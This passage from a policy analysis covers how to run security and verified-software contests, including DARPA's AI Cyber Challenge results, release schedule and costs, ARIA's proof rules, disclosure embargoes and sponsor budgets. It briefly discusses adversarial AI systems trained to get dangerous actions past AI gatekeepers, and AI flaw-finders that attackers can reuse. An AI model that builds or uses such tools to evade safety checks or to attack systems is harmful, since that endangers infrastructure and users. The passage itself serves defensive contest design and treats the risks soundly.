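Most sponsors could use both a hired team and a bounty. The team would first attack every entry, to remove the weak ones and make sure the dull ones get examined. The organisers would then open a bounty on the surviving entries and raise it slowly until the prizes are due. When they award the prizes, they should publish how many searches they know of, what methods people used and how many of the planted flaws were found, so that users of the winning system can estimate for themselves what flaws remain.

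## Limiting misuse of what a challenge produces

A bounty pays for working breaks, which criminals can use until somebody fixes the flaw. Other formats also produce things that could do harm, though less directly. Some findings can help attackers immediately, such as an unpatched flaw or a detailed model of a real power grid. Tools can also do harm, because a program that searches code for flaws works equally well for attackers and defenders. And a contest can speed up AI progress in general, because AI companies can train models on any task that a machine can grade.

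| Format | Findings attackers can use at once | Tools that also serve attackers | Push to AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified code | Few, mostly flaws that a failed proof reveals in software already in use | Few | Strong, because a proof checker can grade unlimited attempts |
| Writing specifications | Almost none | Few | Strong wherever hidden tests do the grading |
| Gatekeepers | Models of real grids or plants, and their weak points | AI systems trained to get dangerous actions past a gatekeeper | Moderate |
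| Bounties and red teams | Working breaks, by design | Automatic flaw-finders | Moderate, because a crash is easy to grade |

Verified code does best in the first two columns, because a verified SSH server is not much use as a weapon. In a gatekeeper contest, the most dangerous product may be the AI system that the organisers use to propose harmful actions. Training it on a model of a real grid would produce a tool for planning blackouts.

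### How DARPA released the results of its AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA had to deal with all three kinds of harm in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). Teams built AI systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. In the 2025 final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on copies of real projects to which the organisers had added flaws.

The planted flaws were easy to contain. DARPA (2025) announced beforehand that they would exist only in the contest's copies of the public code. It also kept the choice of projects secret until the round began (*AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide*, 2025). But the rest of the code was real, so the systems also found real flaws, and the rules gave points for those. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a study of the contest, that eight of the 48 scored challenges had no planted flaws and served only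 as places to look for real ones.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports 18 real flaws. Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which the systems patched 12. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives 27, and says the security firm Ada Logics reproduced all of them before anyone reported them to the projects' maintainers. The count presumably rose as people worked through the results.

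The slides by DARPA's programme manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, set out this release schedule:

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| 8 August 2025 | Four of the seven systems, and a tool that generates test harnesses |
| 10 August | The fifth system |
| 24 August | The last two systems |
| October (planned) | The contest's infrastructure, challenge code, data and logs, "pending disclosure to maintainers" |

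DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) required finalists to publish their systems as open source within two weeks after the final, and allowed DARPA to publish them if the finalists didn't. The challenge and vulnerability data took longer to release than planned, and Zhang and colleagues still described them as awaiting release in February 2026. The AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* now offers the challenges and all seven systems.

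DARPA held back the findings but released the tools that had produced them. On 8 August anyone could download four of the systems, look up which projects the contest had used, and repeat the search. This would have been inexpensive, since the finalists spent about $152 per successful task. Something similar happened on a small scale when some teams gave projects their harnesses (small programs that feed test inputs to a piece of code) before Ada Logics had finished checking the bugs. According to Woeste, this is probably why some projects found and fixed the bugs before anyone reported them. It did no harm because the harnesses went to the maintainers, but an attacker could have used them to find the same bugs.

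The argument for early release is that defenders need cheap tools. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) announced a version of the runner-up's system that runs on an ordinary laptop. After the final, DARPA paid the finalists to find and fix flaws in important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Woeste reports that one team's system has found 62 flaws in 26 projects and that maintainers have patched 36 of those flaws.

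These are good results, but they are weak evidence for open release, because the teams had built the tools themselves and didn't need them published. There is less evidence that outsiders have benefited. Theori, which came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure, and that many organisations struggle to get permission to use such tools; criminals don't need permission.

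DARPA restricted entry to the competition. Every team had to include a US citizen or permanent resident, team leaders could not be on US sanctions lists, and a system with any purpose besides finding and fixing flaws needed written clearance. But an approved open-source licence can't exclude particular users or purposes, so none of these restrictions applied to people who downloaded the systems afterwards.

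A safer schedule would delay each system's public release until maintainers had fixed the flaws it found in the contest or a set deadline had passed. Maintainers could use the system in the meantime.

### ARIA's rule on proofs and code

ARIA's cybersecurity programme requires teams to publish all specifications and proofs but lets them keep ownership of the software. If a team has taken no steps to deploy or commercialise its system within 12 months of the project's end, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else or require an open licence.

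The rule is meant to build trust and encourage adoption, and it does little to prevent misuse. Even if a team owns its code, publishing a proof that others can check will often reveal much of that code, because a proof about a program usually contains the program or a translation of it.

Publishing the proof also shows attackers what it assumes, and therefore where to look for flaws. But the AI agent that attacked the AI-written zlib found both faults without seeing the theorems, so keeping the proof secret would not have delayed an attacker much, and it would have kept users from learning what the guarantee did not cover. ARIA's rule is therefore a good default for a contest, provided the organisers delay publication when a proof attempt has revealed a flaw in software that people already use.

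### Do such contests mainly speed up AI?

In December 2024, Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX Markets launched the AI for Math Fund, with $9.2 million for AI tools for mathematics. *AI for Math Fund announcement* (Constantin, 2024) specifically invited projects on proof assistants and formal verification. The fund was a grant programme, but critics in an online discussion raised an objection that applies equally to prizes.

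One critic argued that guaranteed safe AI is too speculative to count for much in the decision. Without that benefit, the critic said, the fund would mainly draw mathematically talented people into making AI more capable, and it would attract those who think least about the risks. The critic conceded that the fund might only make an inevitable development happen slightly sooner.

A defender of the fund replied that people already use closely related methods to assure real systems, and that other plans for controlling very powerful AI are even more speculative. Others pointed out that AI for programming carries similar risks and matters more. Another sceptic would have preferred to build safety guarantees first and add AI capabilities when they arrived. The defender answered that this was the plan, but it needed some advances in AI.

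The defender is right about software. Microsoft has verified cryptographic code that it had already deployed, and DARPA's HACMS programme protected a real helicopter. These examples show that people can verify programs with clear specifications, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone can guarantee how a powerful AI system will behave in the world, which is what the critic doubted. A sponsor can justify a verified-code contest by its benefits for software security, without assuming that such guarantees are possible for AI.

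Both sides' arguments about capability have weakened. AI systems are now so good at writing proofs that a prize for improving this ability would probably add little to what AI companies already do. Such a prize is therefore less dangerous than it looked in 2024, but also less useful. The advances the defender wanted have largely arrived, so sponsors can now follow the sceptic's suggestion and concentrate on the guarantees.

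A challenge would still advance AI capabilities somewhat. In AIxCC this was deliberate, as one of DARPA's stated objectives was to encourage the adaptation of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, to security work. According to Woeste, one finalist is developing a platform for training and evaluating models and agents. Contests that score specifications could also advance capabilities, because current models are weaker at specifications than at code and have more to gain from graded practice.

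Organisers can reduce this effect by limiting each entrant's graded attempts and by publishing tasks only after the contest. Older tasks are less useful for training, since the best models can already solve many of them. However, other researchers can't check the results until the tasks are public.

### Does proof favour defenders?

In a more ambitious reply to worries about misuse, ARIA argues that attackers' current advantage comes from how people build software and could change. Today attackers need only one way in, while defenders have to close every one. An attack through code works by making a program do something its designers didn't intend. If a proof shows that the program always stays within its specification, and the specification is adequate, no such attack can work.

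Suppose a system accepts data in 100 places, and each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can find and use. If the flaws are independent, the attacker gets in with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

If proofs rule out flaws in 90 of the places, this falls to $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%. If better AI tools then raise the attacker's chance in each unproved place to 5%, it rises to $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, compared with over 99% without any proofs. So the proofs still help a lot, but the unproved parts matter more as attackers improve. This is a good reason to extend proofs from source code to compiled programs and eventually to hardware, as ARIA aims to do.

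ARIA makes this claim only for attacks through code, not for routes such as phishing and misconfiguration. It estimates that attacks through code account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so perfect proofs everywhere would still leave 60–70%. If attackers switched to other routes and caused half as much damage there as the proofs had prevented, the total cost would fall by only 15–20%. ARIA answers that defenders could then concentrate on the remaining routes, which is reasonable but doesn't mean that they would have the advantage overall.

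#### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 3 November, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC said there had been "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining cheap AI models with software originally designed for red teams.

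None of the six attack tools the NCSC named is an AIxCC system. This is only mildly reassuring, because AIxCC systems search source code for flaws and do not break into networks. More importantly, attackers adopt tools built for defence.

The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it saw. Its examples include a forgotten key and an unprotected interface between programs. A proof about a server's code doesn't stop someone from leaving a key where an attacker can find it. Verified software would therefore probably have prevented only some of the autumn attacks, though they don't refute ARIA's argument. ARIA's WireGuard target might do better than most verified software, because its specification covers who may connect and what happens when the owner revokes access.

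David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature. ARIA could still be right about the long term, but replacing the world's software with verified versions will take years, while a tool for finding flaws is useful as soon as it is published. Attack capability is also still rising. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest simulated hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaw. Sponsors should therefore restrict tools more tightly now than ARIA's long-term argument implies.

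### Rules for each format

Contests in verified code need few restrictions if entrants write programs that nobody uses yet. When the target is a library in use, a failed proof can point to the faulty line, so the organisers should keep failed attempts private until they have ruled out a real flaw or the maintainers have fixed it. For tests with known bugs, they should follow DeepMind's example and use bugs that developers fixed long ago.

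The case for using standard test grids in gatekeeper contests is getting stronger, since NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The organisers should also keep their adversarial AI system on their own machines and let entrants test against it only by submitting gatekeepers. They can publish general lessons, such as how often wrong line ratings led to an overload. If finalists run alongside a real control room, the operator should keep the detailed logs, because those logs would show when the grid was closest to its limits.

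Synthetic targets work less well for bounties. AIxCC planted synthetic flaws in real code, and the systems also found real ones. Entirely artificial programs would avoid this problem, but a bounty on them would reveal little about the software people use. Bounties therefore need an embargo, a period during which the finder and the organisers tell only the people who can fix the flaw.

How long the embargo should last depends on where the flaw is. A missing check in a new program that nobody has installed can go public immediately. For a flaw in code that other programs share, such as the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the embargo should end when a fix is available or at a deadline, whichever comes first. Without a deadline, a maintainer could ignore the report indefinitely while other people found the same flaw. If someone else has a 2% chance of finding it each week, the chance over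 a 13-week embargo is $1 - 0.98^{13}$, or about 23%. If AI tools raise the weekly chance to 10%, it becomes about 75%. As tools improve, organisers should shorten embargoes and spend more on help with fixes.

Organisers can also restrict access to the most sensitive targets. Pwn2Own, a contest in breaking into widely used products, requires entrants to have earned at least $15,000 from the bounty programme of its sponsor, the Zero Day Initiative, and to demonstrate their attacks on site. Past earnings are evidence that someone has chosen to report flaws to the sponsor before. The sponsor may admit up to ten entries that don't meet the earnings condition, which leaves some room for newcomers. Restricting access works for a live event or a sealed simulator, but it can't protect anything that the organisers later publish.

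Finally, part of the payment should depend on a fix. AIxCC gave a patch three times the weight of a finding, which encouraged teams to build systems that could repair flaws as well as find them. But if finders got nothing until a fix was ready, a slow maintainer could leave them unpaid, and some might sell the flaw elsewhere. An entrant who stood to lose prize money could also delay the fix on purpose. It would be better to pay half when the organisers confirm a private report and half when the fix is ready, or at the deadline if the delay is not the finder's fault.

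Someone also has to check that the fix works. Zhang and colleagues tested two AI patching tools, both using a model from early 2025, on the planted flaws from AIxCC. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers rejected 38% from one tool and 46% from the other. Some cut off an infinite loop after a fixed number of steps without removing its cause. For verified software, the organisers can demand stronger evidence, namely a proof that the repaired program meets a specification that excludes the flaw. If the flaw was in the compiler or the runtime, though, a proof about the program won't show that the flaw is fixed, so the organisers also have to rerun the original attack and have a person review the change.

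## What sponsors could pay for, and how

How a sponsor pays determines who can afford to enter a contest and who bears the loss when an entry fails. Sponsors have five main ways to pay, and large contests usually combine several.

A winner-takes-all prize costs the sponsor nothing if everyone fails, but the losers have to cover their own costs. Staged prizes divide the money between qualifying rounds and a final, so a small team can use its winnings from one round to pay for its work on the next. Grants with milestones let the sponsor stop paying if a team falls too far behind. Payment per finding, as in a bounty, works well when nobody knows how much there is to find. Compute credits give entrants free use of cloud computers or AI models, but don't pay salaries.

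### When a team can afford to enter

As with bounties, a team that cares only about money will enter if its chance of winning, $p$, times the prize, $W$, covers its cost, $c$:

$$pW \ge c.$$

Suppose five equally good teams each spend £3 million, and one of them is sure to win. Then $p = 1/5$, and the prize has to be at least £15 million for the teams to break even on average. With a £15 million prize, the winner gains £12 million and the other four lose £3 million each. If there is a 40% chance that nobody meets the goal, each team's chance of winning falls to 12% and the prize has to be at least £25 million.

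If the sponsor gives each team a grant of $g$, the condition becomes $pW \ge c - g$. With grants of £2 million each, the prize only has to be £5 million if one team is sure to win. But the grants cost £10 million, so in this calculation the sponsor still spends £15 million in total.

One reason sponsors usually fund entrants is that teams are risk-averse. Few universities or small companies would accept an 80% chance of losing £3 million, even at fair odds, so a prize without grants would have to be well above £15 million to attract them. The drawback of grants is that the sponsor loses £10 million if nobody wins, when a prize alone would have cost it nothing.

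Teams also enter for other benefits, such as publicity or a product they can sell. If these benefits are worth £2 million to each team, a £5 million prize is enough without any grants. A company that hopes to sell a verified SSH server might enter without a grant, but a university group probably couldn't. Small prizes therefore tend to attract people who were going to do much of the work anyway.

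### What the AI Cyber Challenge cost

The best price reference is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which combined staged prizes with compute credits and, after the final, payment per finding. DARPA's programme page, *AIxCC*, lists $29.5 million in prizes, including $7 million for small businesses. Seven small companies received $1 million each to develop their systems (DARPA, 2024). The seven semifinal winners received $2 million each, according to the news site CyberMaterial, and DARPA set aside $8.5 million for the final.

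| Stage | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1 million to each of seven small companies | $7 million |
| Semifinal, 2024 | $2 million to each of the best seven teams | $14 million |
| Final, 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | $8.5 million |

So less than 30% of the prize money depended on the final. Zhang and colleagues count 42 entrants before the semifinal. If all had equal chances, each could expect ($14 million + $8.5 million) / 42, or about $536,000, from the two rounds. A team with average prospects could therefore spend about that much and break even. That is much less than the £3 million in the example above.

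In the final, the teams' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal. Carney originally announced 77% and 61% because the organisers then believed they had planted 70 flaws. DARPA later corrected the count.

#### What $152 per task leaves out

DARPA's figure of about $152 per successful task apparently comes from dividing the $359,000 that the finalists spent on computing and AI models in the scored round by the number of successes, which implies about 2,400 successes. The accuracy figures from Zhang and colleagues imply only about 430 correct submissions without duplicates, or roughly $830 each. Duplicates probably explain most of the difference, since one team's failing system submitted more than 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same flaw. The finalists together spent about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of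 them patched. None of these figures includes salaries.

They also leave out the cost of running the contest. HigherGov's *HR00112590048*, a contract record, shows that DARPA committed $26.0 million, out of a possible $32.0 million, to the company Kudu Dynamics for a software environment to test the entrants' systems. That is 88 cents for every dollar of prizes, and it brings the total to $55.5 million, or about £41 million at $1.34 to the pound. The real total was probably higher, because this excludes DARPA's own staff and the work of more than 100 collaborating organisations. *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from the US government's health research agency, ARPA-H, reports that the agency shared the cost, committing $20 million to the prizes and to helping teams put their systems into use.

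Computing power did not hold the finalists back. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for AI models in the scored round, and none used up either budget. Together they spent about 38% of what was available. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also each donated $50,000 in credits to each of the seven teams for the year of preparation, or $1.05 million altogether.

Expert review costs far more than running the AI. When Zhang and colleagues tested two AI patching tools, experts spent a week checking each tool's results. One tool had produced 57 patches that passed the automatic tests, for $222 in model fees, or about $4 per patch. If an expert costs $4,000 a week, checking cost about $70 per patch. Without this check, a contest would have accepted many bad patches.

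#### What the prizes rewarded

A large prize can reward things the sponsor didn't intend to reward. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to whether the systems kept running. One challenge, built from the network analysis program Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably knocked out two of the leading systems. The researchers estimate that a system which reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three, and third place was worth $1.5 million. DARPA had already held three unscored rehearsal rounds. A sponsor that wants new proof methods should pay for at least as much rehearsal, or the prize may go to the system that runs most reliably.

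The second-place team won $1.5 million more than the third-place team for a lead of 8.7 points out of more than 200. Without the penalties for inaccurate submissions, Theori would have come second instead of third. Such penalties are sensible, but probably no one can set them accurately enough to justify $172,000 per point. Smaller differences between neighbouring prizes would reduce the unfairness and the incentive to argue over results.

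For the finalists' later work on real software, DARPA switched to paying per finding. It set aside another $1.4 million, with at most $200,000 per team. According to Cybersecurity Dive, DARPA paid $830,000 for 83 flaws, an average of $10,000 each. (The article gives $10,000 as the maximum per *project*, and the flaws were in more than 30 projects, so several teams may have earned money from the same project.) DARPA kept the other $570,000. An advantage of paying per finding is that the sponsor doesn't have to guess how much work there will be.

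### ARIA's prices

ARIA pays teams while they work, so its budget is a better guide to what verified software costs to build. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a total budget of £59 million. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals offers £20 million, with about £2.5–3.5 million for each team that builds software and £2–3 million for the red team.

Each building team typically has two to four people. ARIA expects a team to budget up to £200,000 for computing in an average eight-week cycle, or up to £1.4 million over seven cycles. That would be 40% to 56% of a team's funding. The winner of the AI Cyber Challenge spent about $103,000 on computing and AI models in the scored final. ARIA's teams need much more because they develop software and proofs for over a year, whereas the final lasted six days.

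These figures are hard to reconcile with the eight projects that ARIA is funding. Eight building teams at the minimum of £2.5 million would use up the whole £20 million and leave nothing for the red team. With average awards, the total would be

$$8 \times 3 + 2.5 = 26.5$$

million pounds. If one of the eight projects is the red team, the lowest total is £19.5 million, which just fits. Otherwise ARIA must have made smaller awards than planned or found more money. It is still accepting applications, though ARIA says it may make no awards in a given round.

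If eight good teams will work for about £2.2 million each, a sponsor who wants to copy the programme needs less money than the advertised range suggests. Still, £3 million is a reasonable planning figure for a team that has to build and verify something people might use.

### Other possible sponsors

Most other funders in AI safety could pay for a part of a grand challenge but not the whole.

| Sponsor or fund | Size | Usual award | Form |
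|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | $250,000 | $20,000 or $50,000 | Prizes |
| AI for Math Fund | $9.2 million at launch | Varies | Grants |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million, much of it spent | About $450,000 or more | Grants |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million in the first round | £50,000 to £1 million | Grants |
| ARIA | £10–100 million per programme | Up to £3.5 million for cybersecurity teams | Mostly grants |

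SafeBench was a contest for tests of AI safety. Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes* announced three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, with four judges and eleven months for entries. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the contest. Entrants could submit a research paper they had already written, as long as their test came out after the contest opened. The prizes could be small because researchers value a published paper highly in itself. A contest to write specifications could also accept research papers as entries and offer small prizes.

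AI companies and philanthropists fund the AI Safety Fund. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 11 grantees share more than $5 million, and the remaining money is for narrow projects on urgent problems. The UK's Alignment Project is larger. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that it chose 60 projects from over 800 applications, with an average grant of £450,000. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) gives the range as £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, so AI companies will sometimes fund research that a government body selects.

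DARPA also has an open call, *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), which runs until June 2027 and names formal methods as the preferred way to make military software resilient. It offers contracts and grants but gives no total budget. Applicants must submit a short abstract before DARPA invites a full proposal. The call excludes work that applicants have already completed, so it can't be used as a prize. It might pay a team to build a verified system that the team later enters in another organization's contest.

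### Budgets at three sizes

Nobody seems to have published a budget for a grand challenge in provable safety. The budgets below are the author's own rough estimates. They assume that a specialist costs £150,000 a year, or about £3,000 a week, and that each attack on an entry costs £45,000, which follows from ARIA's red team budget. With £1 million, a sponsor might divide the money like this, in thousands of pounds:

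| £ thousand | Verified code | Specifications | Gatekeepers | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, specifications and models | 225 | 360 | 375 | 75 |
| Judging and appeals | 75 | 180 | 75 | 150 |
| Attacks on entries | 90 | 50 | 90 | 180 |
| Grants, fees and credits | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Prizes and rewards | 350 | 200 | 250 | 385 |
| Administration and reserve | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

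In the verified-code contest, one and a half specialist-years go into specifications, and the red team attacks only the best two entries. Ten teams get £15,000 each in credits. If they all have an equal chance of winning, each can also expect £35,000 in prize money on average, which pays one specialist for less than three months. The target therefore has to be something AI agents can mostly do by themselves, such as a few functions from a cryptographic library. A sponsor might well pay for a result that somebody would soon have produced anyway.

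The specification contest is better value. Suppose two specialists each spend a week writing a reference specification for the same problem, and a third spends a week resolving their differences. That costs £9,000 per problem, so £360,000 buys 40 problems. The work is worth paying for twice because a single wrong reference can make many honest entrants lose points. The £50,000 for attacks goes to rival entrants who find wrong outputs that a specification accepts.

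For a gatekeeper contest at this size, two and a half specialist-years would be enough to build a model of a small aircraft and a sealed simulator. Simulating an entry 100,000 times, at a minute per run, takes about 1,700 hours of computing, which probably costs less than a week of a specialist's time. Paying people to decide whether the entrant or the simulator was at fault for a failure costs far more.

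A bounty needs no new systems because it can start with existing verified software. The rewards would pay for 19 findings at £20,000 each, and any money left over could fund further searches. The bounty and the specification contest are probably the best choices for a sponsor with £1 million.

With £10 million, a sponsor can support teams for a year or more. These figures are in millions of pounds:

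| £ million | Verified code | Specifications | Gatekeepers | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, specifications and models | 1.05 | 2.70 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| Judging and appeals | 0.45 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Attacks on entries | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.80 |
| Grants, fees and credits | 4.00 | 2.40 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Prizes and rewards | 3.20 | 2.40 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| Administration and reserve | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
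| Total | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The verified-code budget supports four teams. Each gets a grant of £1 million and can expect another £0.8 million in prizes, so it can afford to spend £1.8 million. That is less than ARIA pays, so the targets should be smaller than a full SSH server. The red team attacks all four entries in each of four rounds. At £45,000 per attack, the 16 attacks cost £720,000.

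The same money supports five gatekeeper teams with £1 million each. It also pays for 20 specialist-years of work on a power grid model, its list of possible errors, the simulator and a public panel to examine the specification. This is the smallest budget at which the grid contest looks practical. The specification contest grows to 300 problems and six teams, with £0.8 million per team in grants and expected prizes. It could then include software with side effects and concurrency, which existing benchmarks mostly leave out.

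At £30 million, the differences between the formats are larger:

| £ million | Verified code | Specifications | Gatekeepers | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, specifications and models | 4.50 | 9.00 | 6.00 | 2.40 |
| Judging and appeals | 2.10 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 4.05 |
| Attacks on entries | 1.89 | 1.50 | 1.35 | 4.50 |
| Grants, fees and credits | 9.00 | 6.40 | 7.20 | 3.00 |
| Prizes and rewards | 9.00 | 8.00 | 7.80 | 13.00 |
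| Administration and reserve | 3.51 | 2.10 | 2.65 | 3.05 |
| Total | 30.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 |

Six verified-code teams could now spend £3 million each, half from grants and half from expected prizes. The red team could attack every entry in seven rounds. Six gatekeeper teams could spend £2.5 million each, and the gatekeeper judging budget includes £3.5 million to run the finalists alongside a real control room.

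The other two formats don't make good use of £30 million. The specification contest would have 1,000 problems, and writing the references would take 60 specialist-years. Finishing them in two years would take 30 full-time specialists who weren't planning to enter, and it isn't clear that so many are available. The bounty could pay for 650 findings at £20,000 each, but there isn't enough verified software in use to justify that, and DARPA couldn't spend all of its $1.4 million even on flaws in ordinary software. A sponsor with this much money should choose verified code or gatekeepers, and run a specification contest and a bounty alongside for £1 million each.

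These budgets may underestimate overheads. The £30 million verified-code contest sets aside £12 million for everything except payments to entrants, or 67p for each pound that entrants receive. The AI Cyber Challenge spent at least 88 cents per dollar on the same basis. At that rate, entrants would get about £16 million instead of £18 million. A proof checker should make judging cheaper than it was for DARPA, but that saving could disappear if the panel has to read long specifications.

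Publicity for a contest will usually mention only the prizes. In the verified-code example, the contest offers £9 million in prizes but costs £30 million, so a sponsor who budgets £10 million for a similar one will run out of money long before the end.

### What each sponsor could realistically do

DARPA has the most relevant experience and could run a contest at any of these sizes. Its mandate is national security, so it would probably choose software that the armed forces use. DARPA also funds such work outside contests. Its *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months, funded jointly with the military services, to apply formal methods to systems in use. In a planned set of smaller projects, a red team would attack each system before and after the tools are applied. A contest should do the same, because comparing the two attacks shows how much the proofs helped.

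ARIA could afford a £10 million or £30 million contest, since ARIA's *Funding* gives £10–100 million as the range for its programmes. But it normally wants most of the work it funds to take place in the UK, which would exclude many possible entrants. It also changes its plans quickly. For example, it cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems and an £18 million award for machine learning. That is sensible for a research funder, because its teams have been paid for the work they have done. But teams in a prize contest spend their own money first and rely on the sponsor's promise, so ARIA, or any sponsor that wants to stay flexible, would have to give the prize money to an independent body before the contest opens.

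The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund are better placed to pay for the parts of a challenge that prize sponsors tend to neglect. A typical Alignment Project grant of £450,000 would pay for 50 reference specifications or three years of specialist work on a grid simulator. Either would be useful even if no contest followed. SafeBench suggests that a small philanthropic fund could run a modest contest alone if judging the entries doesn't require building anything expensive.

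AI companies can most easily give credits and access to their models. They shouldn't choose the tasks or judge the entries if their own staff or models may take part. Credits should work with any company's models. In the AI Cyber Challenge, about 94% of the finalists' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, so offering credits from only one company could easily have changed which systems did well.

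Companies that depend on a piece of software have a more direct reason to pay. A messaging company or a cloud provider could fund a bounty on the cryptographic library it uses and would benefit from every flaw found. It could also promise to adopt the winning system, provided the system meets agreed standards. For an entrant that wants to build a business, that promise might be worth more than the prize. The company would want some influence over the specification in return, which is fair as long as the organisers publish it before anyone enters.

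Sponsors also have to decide what happens if nobody wins. Nobody finished DARPA's first driverless-car race in 2004, but DARPA held another the next year and five vehicles completed the course. Not every sponsor could do that. A small foundation may not be able to leave £5 million unused for three years, and a public body may lose money it doesn't spend in time. Such sponsors should offer staged prizes with a deadline for each stage, and say in advance where unclaimed money will go.

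Staged prizes also protect sponsors if the challenge turns out to be too easy. If better AI cuts the cost of an entry from £3 million to £300,000, the break-even prize for five teams falls from £15 million to £1.5 million. A sponsor who has already promised £15 million will pay ten times what it needed to. Sponsors would be safer fixing the prize for the next stage only, and setting later ones after seeing what the last stage cost the entrants.
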